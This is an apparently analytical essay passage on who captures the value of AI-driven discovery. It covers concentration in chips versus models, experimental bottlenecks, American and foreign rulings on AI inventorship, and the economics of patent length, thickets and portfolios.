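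The example ignores the value that high prices destroy. If demand instead fell in a straight line as the price rose, one company that owned both the right and the compute would still take 50. Users would keep only 25, and the other 25 would be lost because some users would be priced out. Two separate companies that set their prices independently would destroy more value, since each would ignore the sales the other lost when it raised its price. They would take about 22 each, users would keep 11, and 44 would be lost. So a reformer who mainly wants low prices might prefer a single owner, while one who worries about power would probably prefer two.

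The example also assumes the discovery has already been made. If users keep all 100, someone else must have paid for the research. The example assumes equal bargaining power, which a small laboratory negotiating with a giant cloud company won't have. It also covers only a single moment, while over time a high price for compute gives other companies a reason to build more.

Its most important simplification is the assumption that users need compute to use the discovery. They do for a better way to train AI models, but a new electrolyte needs compute only during the search. Once the recipe is public, any chemist can mix it without a data centre. The compute owner has to charge before then, and a customer who expects rivals to copy the recipe at once won't pay much for the search. Abolishing the right would then reduce the compute owner's income too. The warning about shifting value to compute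 owners is therefore strongest for software and for AI research itself.

### Scarce chips and competing models

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found much less competition in the market for AI chips than in the market for AI models. A bank estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia accounted for 98% of sales to data centres of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Several companies further up the supply chain were also near-monopolists. Competition between model developers was fierce. The top-rated model, from OpenAI, had only about a 55% chance of beating the runner-up, from Google DeepMind, when users compared their answers to the same request. Sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all other models about a year earlier. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers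 thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

Economists call this Bertrand competition. When sellers offer nearly the same product, each can win the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, so the price falls until it just covers the cost of serving one more customer. That leaves AI companies nothing to put toward the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending on the largest models had been roughly tripling each year.

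Garicano and Saa-Requejo base a forecast on the same pattern in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026). They argue that model owners are stuck between customers who can switch by changing a setting and suppliers who each have a monopoly. Cheap open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 5%, and reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year.

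Garicano and Saa-Requejo also use EMI as a warning, but they say it spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead, while Teece blames its lack of a service network. Both could be right, and a model owner could have both problems, since it has to pay for the next training run and also rent or buy the chips for it.

The evidence points towards a scarcity of chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an industry analysis of the production line on which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips. AI chips took 9% of the line's output in 2025, and the analysts expected that share to rise to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Chip rental prices were rising, even for older chips, while the price of using a model of a given ability had been falling. This roughly matches the top right-hand corner of the two-by-two table.

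One part of their account isn't quite consistent, however. They say that Nvidia and TSMC ration chips and keep prices well below what buyers would pay, to help the market grow. If so, some of the scarcity value goes to the companies that ordered early and have long-term contracts at the lower price, which are mostly the owners of large data centres.

Few others could spend as much as these companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an analysts' consensus that the four largest would spend $665 billion in 2026. By autumn, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion between them, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's total for future commitments by those four and Oracle. The total of more than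 $3 trillion includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it doesn't measure how much computing power they will own.

A commitment of $3 trillion is an enormous barrier to entry. But five companies building at once could also end up with more capacity than they can rent out at a good price, which would shift the compute column of the table from concentrated towards competitive. The outcome depends on whether demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips, as it evidently had in 2026.

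In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) doubts that competition will win in the end. Moggi argues that the industry becomes concentrated because it makes progress by using more chips and data each time, and each round of spending gives the biggest companies advantages in the next. Moggi also warns that high revenue per employee doesn't prove high productivity, because a company that can charge for access to scarce infrastructure will have it regardless. The argument about spending is persuasive for compute but less persuasive for models, because many companies have caught up, including Elon Musk's xAI, which Korinek and Vipra ranked third in the world 17 months after its founding.

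Korinek and Vipra think the competition may not last. Many online markets began with several companies losing money and ended with one or two that could raise their prices. Some of the causes are weaker in AI, since one person's use of a chatbot doesn't make it much more useful to anyone else. But if the cost of training grows faster than the market, the market will support fewer and fewer model owners. And if a company's best internal model speeds up its work on the next one, the leader could extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra's evidence for this feedback loop, at the time they wrote, was that AI was producing a quarter of the new code at Google. More recent evidence from Anthropic is much stronger. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that such a loop would be the extreme exception to their forecast.

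### What stays scarce when thinking is cheap

Compute isn't the bottleneck in every field, and the model by Jones provides a way to calculate how much the other ones matter. With bottlenecks of the strength that Jones considers typical, the most that AI could multiply the rate of progress for a given research budget is

*1 / (h × (1 − m))²*

where *m* is the share of research spending that now goes on machines, materials and buildings, and *h* is the fraction of people's current research tasks that AI leaves to them. Jones sets *m* at one third. If machines became infinitely good at what they already do but took over nothing new, *h* would be 1 and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of human tasks, progress would be four times as fast, and with nine tenths it would be 225 times as fast.

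Even 2.25 is a high estimate, because it assumes that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely good too. If AI can do only half of the work that machines do now, the figure drops to 1.44. Jones checks this against economics, where a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much.

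Jones's model also implies that as AI improves, a larger share of research spending goes to whoever does the tasks it can't. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the budget, and then become 100 times as productive at the same price. Under Jones's formulas, progress roughly doubles, while the machines' share of the budget falls from 33% to about 5%. A monopolist could resist this fall by raising its prices, but the owner of an AI model with several close competitors couldn't.

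In the physical sciences, many of the remaining tasks are experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) argues that as the cost of producing hypotheses approaches zero, laboratory experiments become the bottleneck. Software can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists still have to make a crystal to find out whether it is useful. Testing a theory in particle physics may require time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which took years to build and is in demand from many other physicists.

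The problem is worst in medicine. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and the inflation-adjusted cost has doubled about every nine years. Trials also need volunteers, who are in limited supply. AI could worsen the shortage by designing treatments for small groups of patients, because each treatment must be tested on volunteers from its group. Past medical records can suggest which treatments might work, but they can't replace a trial, because patients who got a drug may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

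Bottlenecks can also ease. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Simulations can rule out bad candidates before anyone pays for an experiment, and laboratory robots may help too. But a drug for a slowly developing disease would still need a long trial, because researchers would have to wait for volunteers to age.

An input can be scarce without a single company controlling it. Trials are expensive, but many drug companies, universities and hospitals can run them. Without an exclusive right, the company that paid $2.6 billion might never get it back. In the two-by-two example, removing the right might not leave users with 100, because there might be no drug.

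Data and the ability to use AI well are even more widely spread. Korinek and Vipra expect manufacturers to get the most from AI by adapting it to their own production records. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think much of AI's value will go to organisations that manage to rebuild their work around it. A tax office could use AI to pick out suspicious returns, but it would still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a slightly better model wouldn't help much with that. American hospitals got $27 billion in federal money from 2009 to digitise their records, but more than a decade later doctors were spending about half the day filling them in. If this is the usual pattern, thousands of users own the scarce asset, and no AI company can easily take it from them.

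The electrolyte is probably such a case. The battery manufacturer has the chemists, the factory and the customers, and it can choose among several models of similar quality. Without a patent, most of the benefit would go to drivers. By contrast, a better method for training AI models needs no patients or factory, so if it were free to all, the largest compute owners might gain the most.

In AI research, the same companies increasingly hold both the exclusive rights to discoveries and the compute. Korinek and Vipra describe how Google designs its own AI chips as well as its models, how Nvidia began offering models alongside its chips, and how Microsoft, through its investment in OpenAI, became for a time OpenAI's only cloud provider. *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime* (Rikap, 2024) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent had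 hundreds of research collaborations with other organisations but shared ownership of at most 0.3% of their patents with them. Patents are only one measure of who owns the results of joint work, and partners may have received money or access to computers in return. Still, a company that owns both the data centre and the rights to what its partners discover there has little to lose if the law weakens its control over only one of them.

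## Who counts as the inventor when an AI does the research

Companies own most patents, but under American law they get the rights from the people who made the inventions, usually through an employment contract. If no person legally counts as the inventor, the company has nobody to get the rights from. The battery manufacturer that rented an AI model to find an electrolyte would therefore have to show that at least one of its chemists was an inventor, though the chemists may have done little more than mix what the model recommended.

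### Conception

American courts look for the person who conceived the invention. That person must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", a phrase that goes back to an 1890 treatise. The idea has to be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research. The goal of finding a liquid that lets a car charge in ten minutes in freezing weather is not a conception, but a list of salts and solvents with their proportions can be one, even if its author never enters a laboratory and isn't sure that the mixture will work.

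The best-known example is AZT, the first drug approved against HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using it against the virus, and government scientists then showed in tests that it was active. In 1994 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that the company's scientists had already conceived the inventions in five of the six disputed patents. The government scientists had only confirmed that the idea worked, so they weren't joint inventors of those five.

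The courts that ruled out AI inventors relied on the wording of patent law rather than on the idea that conception happens in a mind. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. It therefore didn't need to decide whether DABUS could think. It also left open whether a person can patent something invented with an AI's help.

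The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the inventions because he owned the machine. The European Patent Office refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2021, as did Japan's Intellectual Property High Court in January 2025. China's patent office requires inventors to be natural persons, and India's has objected to DABUS on similar grounds. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether applications deserve a patent. Germany's highest civil court required a human inventor in 2024 but let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

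Copyright has a similar rule. Thaler tried to register a picture as his machine's work, and a federal appeals court held in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author. In 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

These rulings have limited practical effect because few applicants want to name a machine as the inventor. The British judges remarked that Thaler might well have fared differently if he had called himself the inventor and DABUS a sophisticated tool. Most companies will do that, so the important question is how much a person has to contribute to count as the inventor.

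### The American guidance of November 2025

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to judge people who invent with AI by the same test as human joint inventors. Under that test, each person has to make a contribution that is significant when measured against the whole invention, and has to do more than explain what the field already knew.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this. The office reasoned that the test for joint inventors doesn't apply to one person working with an AI, because an AI isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. Examiners now ask only whether the person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. They must treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when it generates ideas. The test for joint inventors still applies when two or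 more people work together.

The new rule is probably more lenient in practice, although read literally it could be harder on a lone researcher, who used to need a significant contribution and now needs the complete idea. Examiners generally presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) also argue that the administration changed but the law didn't, and that the guidance shifts examiners' emphasis toward granting more patents.

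The guidance tells examiners how to handle applications, but it doesn't bind courts, which interpret the Patent Act for themselves. A later administration could also replace it as easily as this one replaced the previous guidance. The patent office can therefore readily grant a patent that a court invalidates years later, when a competitor questions what the named inventor actually did.

### Four cases

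If a chemist works out the composition of a new electrolyte and asks a model to check it by simulation, the chemist is the inventor, even if nobody could have done the simulation by hand. The model has tested someone else's idea, as the government scientists did with AZT.

Now suppose the chemist sets tight limits on the ingredients, the cost and the freezing point, gets twenty candidates from the model and picks the one that works. This is the hardest case, and two older decisions about human chemists support different answers. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a court held that the person who screened compounds and confirmed that one was active was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the patent office's appeal board held that a researcher who identified the active structure among several was the inventor, because nobody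 had conceived it earlier.

If the model's list counts as an earlier conception, the chemist only tested it, but if a machine can't conceive anything, the chemist was the first to have the complete idea. The USPTO's view of AI as a tool favours the chemist, but taken too far, it would make anyone who read the model's output an inventor.

IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether an engineer can explain why one candidate works and the others don't. An engineer who can has, in effect, described the invention in the detail the law demands, while one who can't has a much weaker claim. On this view, the manufacturer's chemists would have a stronger claim if they had picked the fourteenth mixture because of its structure than if they had made all twenty and kept whichever charged fastest. The best evidence for such a claim is the rejected candidates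 and the reasons for rejecting them, which companies tend to throw away.

Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had used generative models to produce nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics, then filtered these down to 22 to make and test. One of these, DN1, was strongly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria, but they didn't know DN1's structure until the software produced it.

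In a third case, the user asks only for an electrolyte that charges in ten minutes. Proposing a problem doesn't make someone an inventor, and a timestamp on the prompt doesn't change that. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), relays advice from the American law firm Nixon Peabody on what might qualify someone as an inventor. A researcher who supplies particular patients' genetic data and asks for genes that meet stated conditions has a fairly good claim. One who asks for every possible treatment in all available cancer data would have to show some creative selection or testing afterwards.

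Finally, suppose a company tells its agents to look for anything valuable, and one of them decides by itself to work on electrolytes, finds one and has it tested. Because no person chose even the problem, the result has no human inventor under any of these tests unless someone then improves on it. This case could matter most for the concentration of power, because the companies that have automated the most research would have the fewest people who could honestly sign as inventors.

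### An algorithm with a candid acknowledgement

Suppose three computer scientists publish a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. They write in the paper that an AI model came up with the main ideas and that they only verified, simplified and clarified them.

If they tried to patent those main ideas, that statement would be a challenger's best evidence. Verifying an idea isn't conceiving it, as the AZT case shows. But if they simplified the algorithm by changing its steps, and claimed only their own version, they might have conceived at least part of it. Crediting the model would do them little harm as academics, but a company hoping for a patent would have a strong reason to describe the same work differently.

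They would also face the obstacle that American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, whoever had them. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* describes a dispute over patterns of signal points used to transmit data. The court rejected claims to the general idea of optimising such patterns for a measure of capacity, but claims to specific patterns fared better. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions. The spanning-tree algorithm itself is therefore probably free for everyone to use, although a network switch that applied it in a particular way might be patentable.

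### Who gains if there is no inventor

Suppose the manufacturer patents its electrolyte and sues a rival for using it. The rival's lawyers obtain the prompts, which contain only a goal, and the court invalidates the patent because no chemist conceived the mixture. The patent office has already published the recipe, so every battery maker can now use it. The manufacturer has lost both the patent and the secret, while the rival benefits immediately and drivers benefit as prices fall.

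A manufacturer that expected this could keep the recipe secret instead. It would then keep the profit until someone else found the same mixture, and drivers might wait much longer for cheaper batteries. So the human-inventor rule puts a discovery in the public domain only if someone publishes it.

Companies accused of patent infringement have good reason to question who conceived the invention. *Who Invented That?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises them to look for evidence of how the inventors used AI. But American courts presume that a granted patent is valid, so the accused company must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog points out that records too sparse to show who conceived the invention are also too sparse to show that the named inventor didn't.

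That presumption is less useful outside court. A company that wants to license a patent may have to show a cautious buyer who invented what. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers should price uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk. Even a failed challenge is expensive to defend against, which probably favours large companies over small ones, whichever side they are on.

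### Could one claim sink a whole patent?

A patent ends with numbered claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from making or using. *AI Generated Inventions*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that courts consider conception claim by claim and that each claim needs a human inventor. If people conceived nine claims and a model produced the tenth, the patent would probably lose only the tenth.

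商傳媒 reports a more alarming possibility, again from Nixon Peabody, that the tenth claim could void the other nine. The idea comes from *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case unrelated to AI that the Federal Circuit decided in April 2026. Fortress Iron owned two patents on cable railings and sued a competitor. During the case it conceded that the patents should have named two employees of its Chinese quality-control contractor, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, as co-inventors. It found Lin and added him, but it couldn't find Huang.

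A court can correct a list of inventors only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard. Since Fortress couldn't notify Huang, it couldn't correct the list, and both patents were invalid in their entirety. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), the judges held that a patent must name all of its inventors. In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Fortress objected that the ruling gives every co-inventor a veto over a patent, even one who has signed away all rights to it. By then, the company had found Huang and asked the patent office to add him.

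Extending the ruling to AI would mean treating a model that contributed to the tenth claim like Huang, as an inventor whom the patent should have named, except that no search could ever find a person to add. Under *Thaler v. Vidal*, a machine can't be an inventor, so the nine good claims would have a complete list of inventors and only the tenth would lack an inventor. Under the Patent Act, each claim is also presumed valid independently of the others.

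Losing one claim therefore looks much more likely than losing the whole patent, though no court has ruled on the point. VK Law's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* uses the danger of losing whole patents to argue for the USPTO's approach. If judges recognised AI as a joint inventor under the present statute, they would cast doubt on every patent that had left out an AI inventor, and judges usually avoid conclusions like that if they can.

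In a more ordinary case, the members of a team trade ideas with a model for weeks, and their records can't show which of them conceived the result. An omitted human co-inventor may then turn up during a lawsuit, as Lin and Huang did.

### The model's developer as co-inventor

If the model can't be an inventor, perhaps the people who built it can. This matters because in the United States each co-inventor presumptively owns a share of the entire patent and can use or license the invention without paying the others. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), a technician, Young Jae Choi, had contributed to two of the 55 claims in a surgical instrument patent that didn't name him as an inventor. He granted a licence to U.S. Surgical, which the patent's owner was suing. Because Choi co-owned the whole patent and wouldn't join the lawsuit, it failed.

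IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* imagines a technology company that trains a model to design better battery materials. A university scientist who had no part in building the model uses it, finds a new compound and applies for a patent. The article argues that the developers might be co-inventors, because under the USPTO's 2024 guidance someone who trained an AI to get a particular solution to a specific problem could qualify if the training contributed significantly to the invention.

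The office has since withdrawn that guidance, but the argument can still be made, because developers are people and the old test still applies between people. Developers would have more trouble showing conception, since an engineer who trains a model to find good electrolytes doesn't have a definite idea of the one a stranger will find with it two years later. Joint inventors must also have worked together in some way, and selling someone access to a model is hardly collaboration. A commenter on the IPWatchdog article similarly objected that developers don't guide a model towards any particular user's answer when they build it.

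The answer could be different for a custom project. If a model owner's engineers spend months with a drug company's chemists, choosing a target and narrowing the range of molecules, some of the engineers may well be joint inventors. The companies would normally agree beforehand on who owns the results. The developer of a general-purpose model that anyone can rent almost certainly has no share in its customers' inventions. Inventorship law therefore favours users over model owners, and a model owner that wants part of its customers' discoveries has to get it by contract.

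### Proposals to change the rule

Some patent lawyers want Congress to stop requiring named inventors. The owner of an invention could then apply for a patent whether or not a human had conceived it. Congress would replace "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity" and abolish the oath inventors have to sign. Companies would no longer have a reason to exaggerate what their employees did, and they could safely publish discoveries they might otherwise keep secret. Congress could instead forbid challenges to a patent on the ground that an AI had conceived the invention, but that would reward people for pretending to have invented things.

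The IPWatchdog commenter objects that the US Constitution lets Congress grant patents only to human inventors, so the change would need a constitutional amendment. This seems doubtful, because the Constitution refers to "inventors" without defining them, and the Federal Circuit based its decision against Thaler on the wording of the Patent Act.

A more practical difficulty is deciding who owns an invention that no person made. When a manufacturer rents a model, the manufacturer and the model's owner could both claim the invention, and their contract would probably settle who owns it. Allowing owners to file for patents would also make the output of fully autonomous agents patentable. If such inventions should be patentable at all, a company with enough computing power to run many of these agents could then patent discoveries in industries where it employs no experts.

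Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal campaign, would go further and recognise the AI itself as the inventor. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), he argued that this would encourage people to build inventive machines. By default, the patent would belong to the machine's owner, not the AI. That is a sensible rule for a laboratory that owns its system. But if the manufacturer rented the model, the rule could give the electrolyte patent to the model's owner unless the manufacturer had negotiated otherwise. That would be a large transfer from users to the companies that already control the models.

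*Artificial Inventorship* instead proposes weaker protection for inventions to which AI contributed more. A patent is supposed to encourage people to invent, and an AI needs no encouragement. On this argument, scaling protection to the human contribution would give the public greater access to inventions without reducing their supply. It would also stop dominant companies from getting long-term exclusivity in fields they know nothing about merely because they own "inventing-machines".

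This is the only one of the three proposals aimed at the concentration of power, but the human contribution would be very hard to measure. Applicants would have an even stronger reason to overstate it, and the records are often poor. The argument also overlooks the people who pay for everything other than the idea. Suppose a chemist who supplied a quarter of the conception of a new drug got a patent lasting five years instead of 20. If testing took eight years, the patent would expire before anyone could sell the drug. A new method for training AI models needs no such testing, so a company could profit from it well within five years, or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

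## Patents when inventing is cheap

Even if the law let companies patent machine-made inventions, such patents might not do any good. In *AI-Generated Inventions: Implications for the Patent System*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2024) imagine an "invention machine" that produces inventions without human help and at no cost. They ask whether patents would still be justified as a way to encourage people to invent, turn inventions into products and license them to others. They favour patents for the machine's inventions, but call the case "uneasy".

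### The incentive to invent

A machine can invent without the incentive of a patent. If a model finds a better electrolyte over a weekend for the price of the computing, a patent could give its owner nearly 20 years of exclusivity over something that would have been found anyway. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, De Rassenfosse (2026) warns that such patents could be windfalls and argues that the dispute over machine inventors has distracted from this problem.

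Someone still has to pay for the system that makes the inventions. If a company spends $1 billion on a system that makes 10,000 useful inventions, each one costs $100,000, which a patent on a modestly successful product would repay many times over. The company might still have built the system if it could patent the system itself but none of its inventions. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, that depends on what the system costs and how well its owner can profit from inventions without patents.

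The leading models of 2026 are an easier case, because their developers can rent them out to write code and do office work. OpenAI had reason to build its models without the promise of a patent on every molecule they might design. A company that builds a system only to design catalysts, and has nothing else to sell, has a much better claim to patents. Research may also remain expensive even if inventing becomes cheap. Cuntz and colleagues cite a study that found research became more capital-intensive when companies adopted deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

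### The incentive to bring an invention to market

If the electrolyte recipe were public and free, the first manufacturer to use it would still have to spend $40 million proving the mixture safe in cars and adapting its production line. Its rivals could then copy the proven version and skip most of that expense. Each manufacturer would prefer somebody else to go first, so the recipe might sit unused.

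Economists call this the free-good problem. Nobody can charge for something that everyone can have for free, so nobody invests in selling it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of a Swiss company that sells cans of mountain air, which makes sense only where clean air is scarce. Patents create this kind of scarcity artificially.

Their main evidence is the American government's experience with its own patents. Before 1980, the government usually kept the patents on inventions it funded and licensed them only non-exclusively, so no company could exclude competitors. A government report found that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents held by federal agencies. Where the government had let companies keep title to the inventions, the figure was 25% to 30%. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and public research organisations patent federally funded inventions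 and license them exclusively. University patenting and licensing income then rose.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody divided the patents between the two groups at random. Suppose federal money produced 1,000 inventions, of which 100 were worth selling, and companies used all 100 no matter who owned them. The companies that did the research would have tried to keep the promising ones. If they kept 300 inventions, including 80 of the 100 worth selling, 27% of them would be in use. The government would have the other 700, including the remaining 20 worth selling, and 3% of those would be in use. These percentages are close to the real ones, even though exclusive rights made no difference in this example.

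The rise in university income isn't conclusive either, because a university that starts charging for something companies used to take for free will also report more income. The free-good problem is probably real for products that are expensive to develop and easy to copy, but the Bayh-Dole figures can't show how common it is.

### The incentive to license

A patent also makes an invention easier to sell, since the owner can show it to a buyer without losing control of it. Patents help buyers find sellers too. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a study which found that licensing deals happened sooner once the United States began publishing applications 18 months after filing instead of only after granting the patent.

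They speculate that invention machines will increase the need for such deals, because building one takes very different skills from running a factory. Teece's argument also suggests that a model owner without a patent might buy a battery factory. A patent would let it license its electrolyte to every battery maker, which gives it less reason to buy one.

This argument applies to model owners that make discoveries for themselves. When a battery manufacturer rents a model, the company that gets the discovery already has a factory, so no one needs to transfer it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report estimates that owners ever sell or otherwise transfer only about 12% to 16% of American patents, though an owner can also license a patent without transferring it.

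### How long exclusivity has to last

How many years of exclusivity an inventor needs depends on how much there is to pay back. Suppose a product costs *C* at the start and then earns a profit of *p* a year until rivals may copy it, when the profit drops to zero. With an interest rate of *r*, profits that arrive later are worth less today, and *T* years of profit are worth

*p × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r*

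The company breaks even when this equals *C*, which happens after

*T = −ln(1 − rC/p) / r*

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows three cases with a profit of $10 million a year and an interest rate of 5%.

| Product | Cost to recover | Exclusivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive to invent, nothing to test | $100 million | About 14 years |
| Cheap to invent, nothing to test | $10 million | About 1 year |
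| Cheap to invent, $80 million of testing | $90 million | About 12 years |

When AI cuts the cost of inventing by nine tenths, the first product becomes like the second, as software often is, and needs about one year of protection instead of 14. A 20-year patent on it would bring in profits with a present value of about $126 million, for an outlay of $10 million. The third product is more like a drug, and cheaper invention barely lowers its total cost because most of the money goes on trials. De Rassenfosse likewise argues that patent law has to preserve incentives in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

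The formula underestimates how long a drug's patent must last because it assumes that sales begin at once. Suppose instead that the company spends $10 million on the invention, files for a patent and then spends $10 million a year on eight years of trials. With interest, it has about $113 million to recover by the time the drug goes on sale. The company now needs almost 17 years of exclusive sales, but a patent that lasts 20 years from filing has only 12 left. American law can restore some of the lost time, but the extended patent can last no more than 14 years after approval.

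Cheap inventing could also reduce *p*. If rivals can use AI to design slightly different molecules that avoid the patent, the drug's profit might fall from $10 million a year to $4 million. Even a patent that lasted forever would then be worth only $80 million, so the company could never recover the $90 million in the table. A longer patent wouldn't help, but one that covered more similar molecules might.

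### The best length for a patent

A patent that lasts just long enough to recover the cost of developing one product will be too long for some inventions and too short for others. A longer term encourages inventions that wouldn't otherwise have been worth the money, but it also prolongs high prices on inventions that would have been made anyway. The economist William Nordhaus worked out how to balance these effects in 1969. In his theory, which *Patents and Research Investments* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2016) restates, the best term is the one at which another year would add as much harm as benefit.

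Suppose there are 100 inventions under the current patent term, and another year of exclusivity on each would cost the public $5 million in lost use, or $500 million in total. If each additional invention is worth $100 million to the public, the longer term is worthwhile only if it leads to more than five additional inventions.

When inventing becomes cheap, an extra year of patent protection does more harm, because many more inventions would appear without it. It probably also does less good, because fewer inventions depend on a longer patent. This is an argument for shorter patents on software. For drugs that need long trials, the extra year may still decide whether a company goes ahead. Budish and colleagues similarly reason that patents should last longer for drugs than for software if software is more likely to be developed without them.

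The hardest number to find is how much extra research a longer patent would produce. Budish and colleagues conclude that, after nearly half a century of work, there is "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on it. One study they review found that Japanese companies didn't increase their research spending after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988. Another found no measurable increase in domestic research after major changes to patent protection in 60 countries over 150 years. But companies invent for the world market, so a change in one fairly small country might not affect their plans much.

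Budish and colleagues' own work on cancer drugs suggests the opposite. Companies invest more in drugs that need shorter trials, which leave more of the patent to run. If the patent were the only reason, an extra year of protection would raise research investment by 7% to 24%. They call this a very strong assumption, because companies could prefer short trials for other reasons. All of this evidence comes from research done by people. The theory gives good grounds for treating software and drugs differently, but nobody can use it to decide whether a software patent should last three years or ten.

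### Portfolios, thickets and lawsuits

A company with an invention machine could collect patents much faster than its rivals. A large portfolio can deter competitors even if most of its patents are weak. Suppose a start-up develops a new battery, and each patent owned by a large competitor has a one in a thousand chance of covering it and surviving in court. If these chances are independent, a competitor with 100 patents has about a 10% chance of stopping the start-up with at least one of them, and a competitor with 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. An investor who knew only the size of the portfolio might well refuse to fund the start-up.

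De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which expanding one company's patent portfolio always reduces its rival's incentive to develop a new product. They point out that an invention machine costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner would eventually patent inventions of very low value. Beyond that point, another patent is worth having only because it makes the portfolio more threatening. King also expects AI scientists to increase the strategic use of patents.

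If many companies own machines that can invent, they may create a patent thicket, in which many overlapping patents cover a single product. If a phone uses technology from 50 owners and each asks for 2% of the phone's price, nothing is left for the manufacturer. Large manufacturers usually avoid this problem by cross-licensing, or letting each other use their patents. A newcomer with few patents has little to offer in exchange, so thickets can favour established companies even when no single company owns a large share of the patents.

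Cross-licensing doesn't work against companies that own patents but make no products. Critics accuse these companies, known as patent assertion entities, of using weak patents to extract settlements. If defending a lawsuit costs $2 million, a manufacturer may pay $500,000 to end it even if the patent is probably invalid. Cheap inventing would make it easier to build up patents for this purpose, although filing fees and legal bills would still limit how many were worth having. These companies can take money from AI developers as well as from start-ups, so their growth would be wasteful but wouldn't necessarily concentrate power.

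### What patent counts show in 2026

Patents on AI itself have multiplied. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, counted 37,808 new patent families in generative AI in 2025, up from 18,862 in 2024. A patent family is the set of applications that cover one invention in different countries. American applications across all fields fell by 9% after a record high in 2024, according to *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026), from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, so the growth in AI patents wasn't part of a general rise.

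Ownership isn't very concentrated by these measures. The 25 largest owners in WIPO's ranking held about 24,000 generative AI patent families published since 2014, somewhat more than a fifth of the total. But one company can change the ranking quickly. The Japanese investment and telecommunications group SoftBank took first place with 2,985 families, nearly all of which it filed in 2023 and WIPO counted in 2025. For AI as a whole, IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) ranked Samsung first in 2025 with 2,162 applications, about 1% of the world total.

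The companies with the most patents aren't the ones with the best models. IFI CLAIMS found 35 patent applications from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic, and none from DeepSeek or xAI. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and moving quickly. If patents were the main source of power in AI, Samsung, Tencent and SoftBank would be more likely to hold it than Anthropic.

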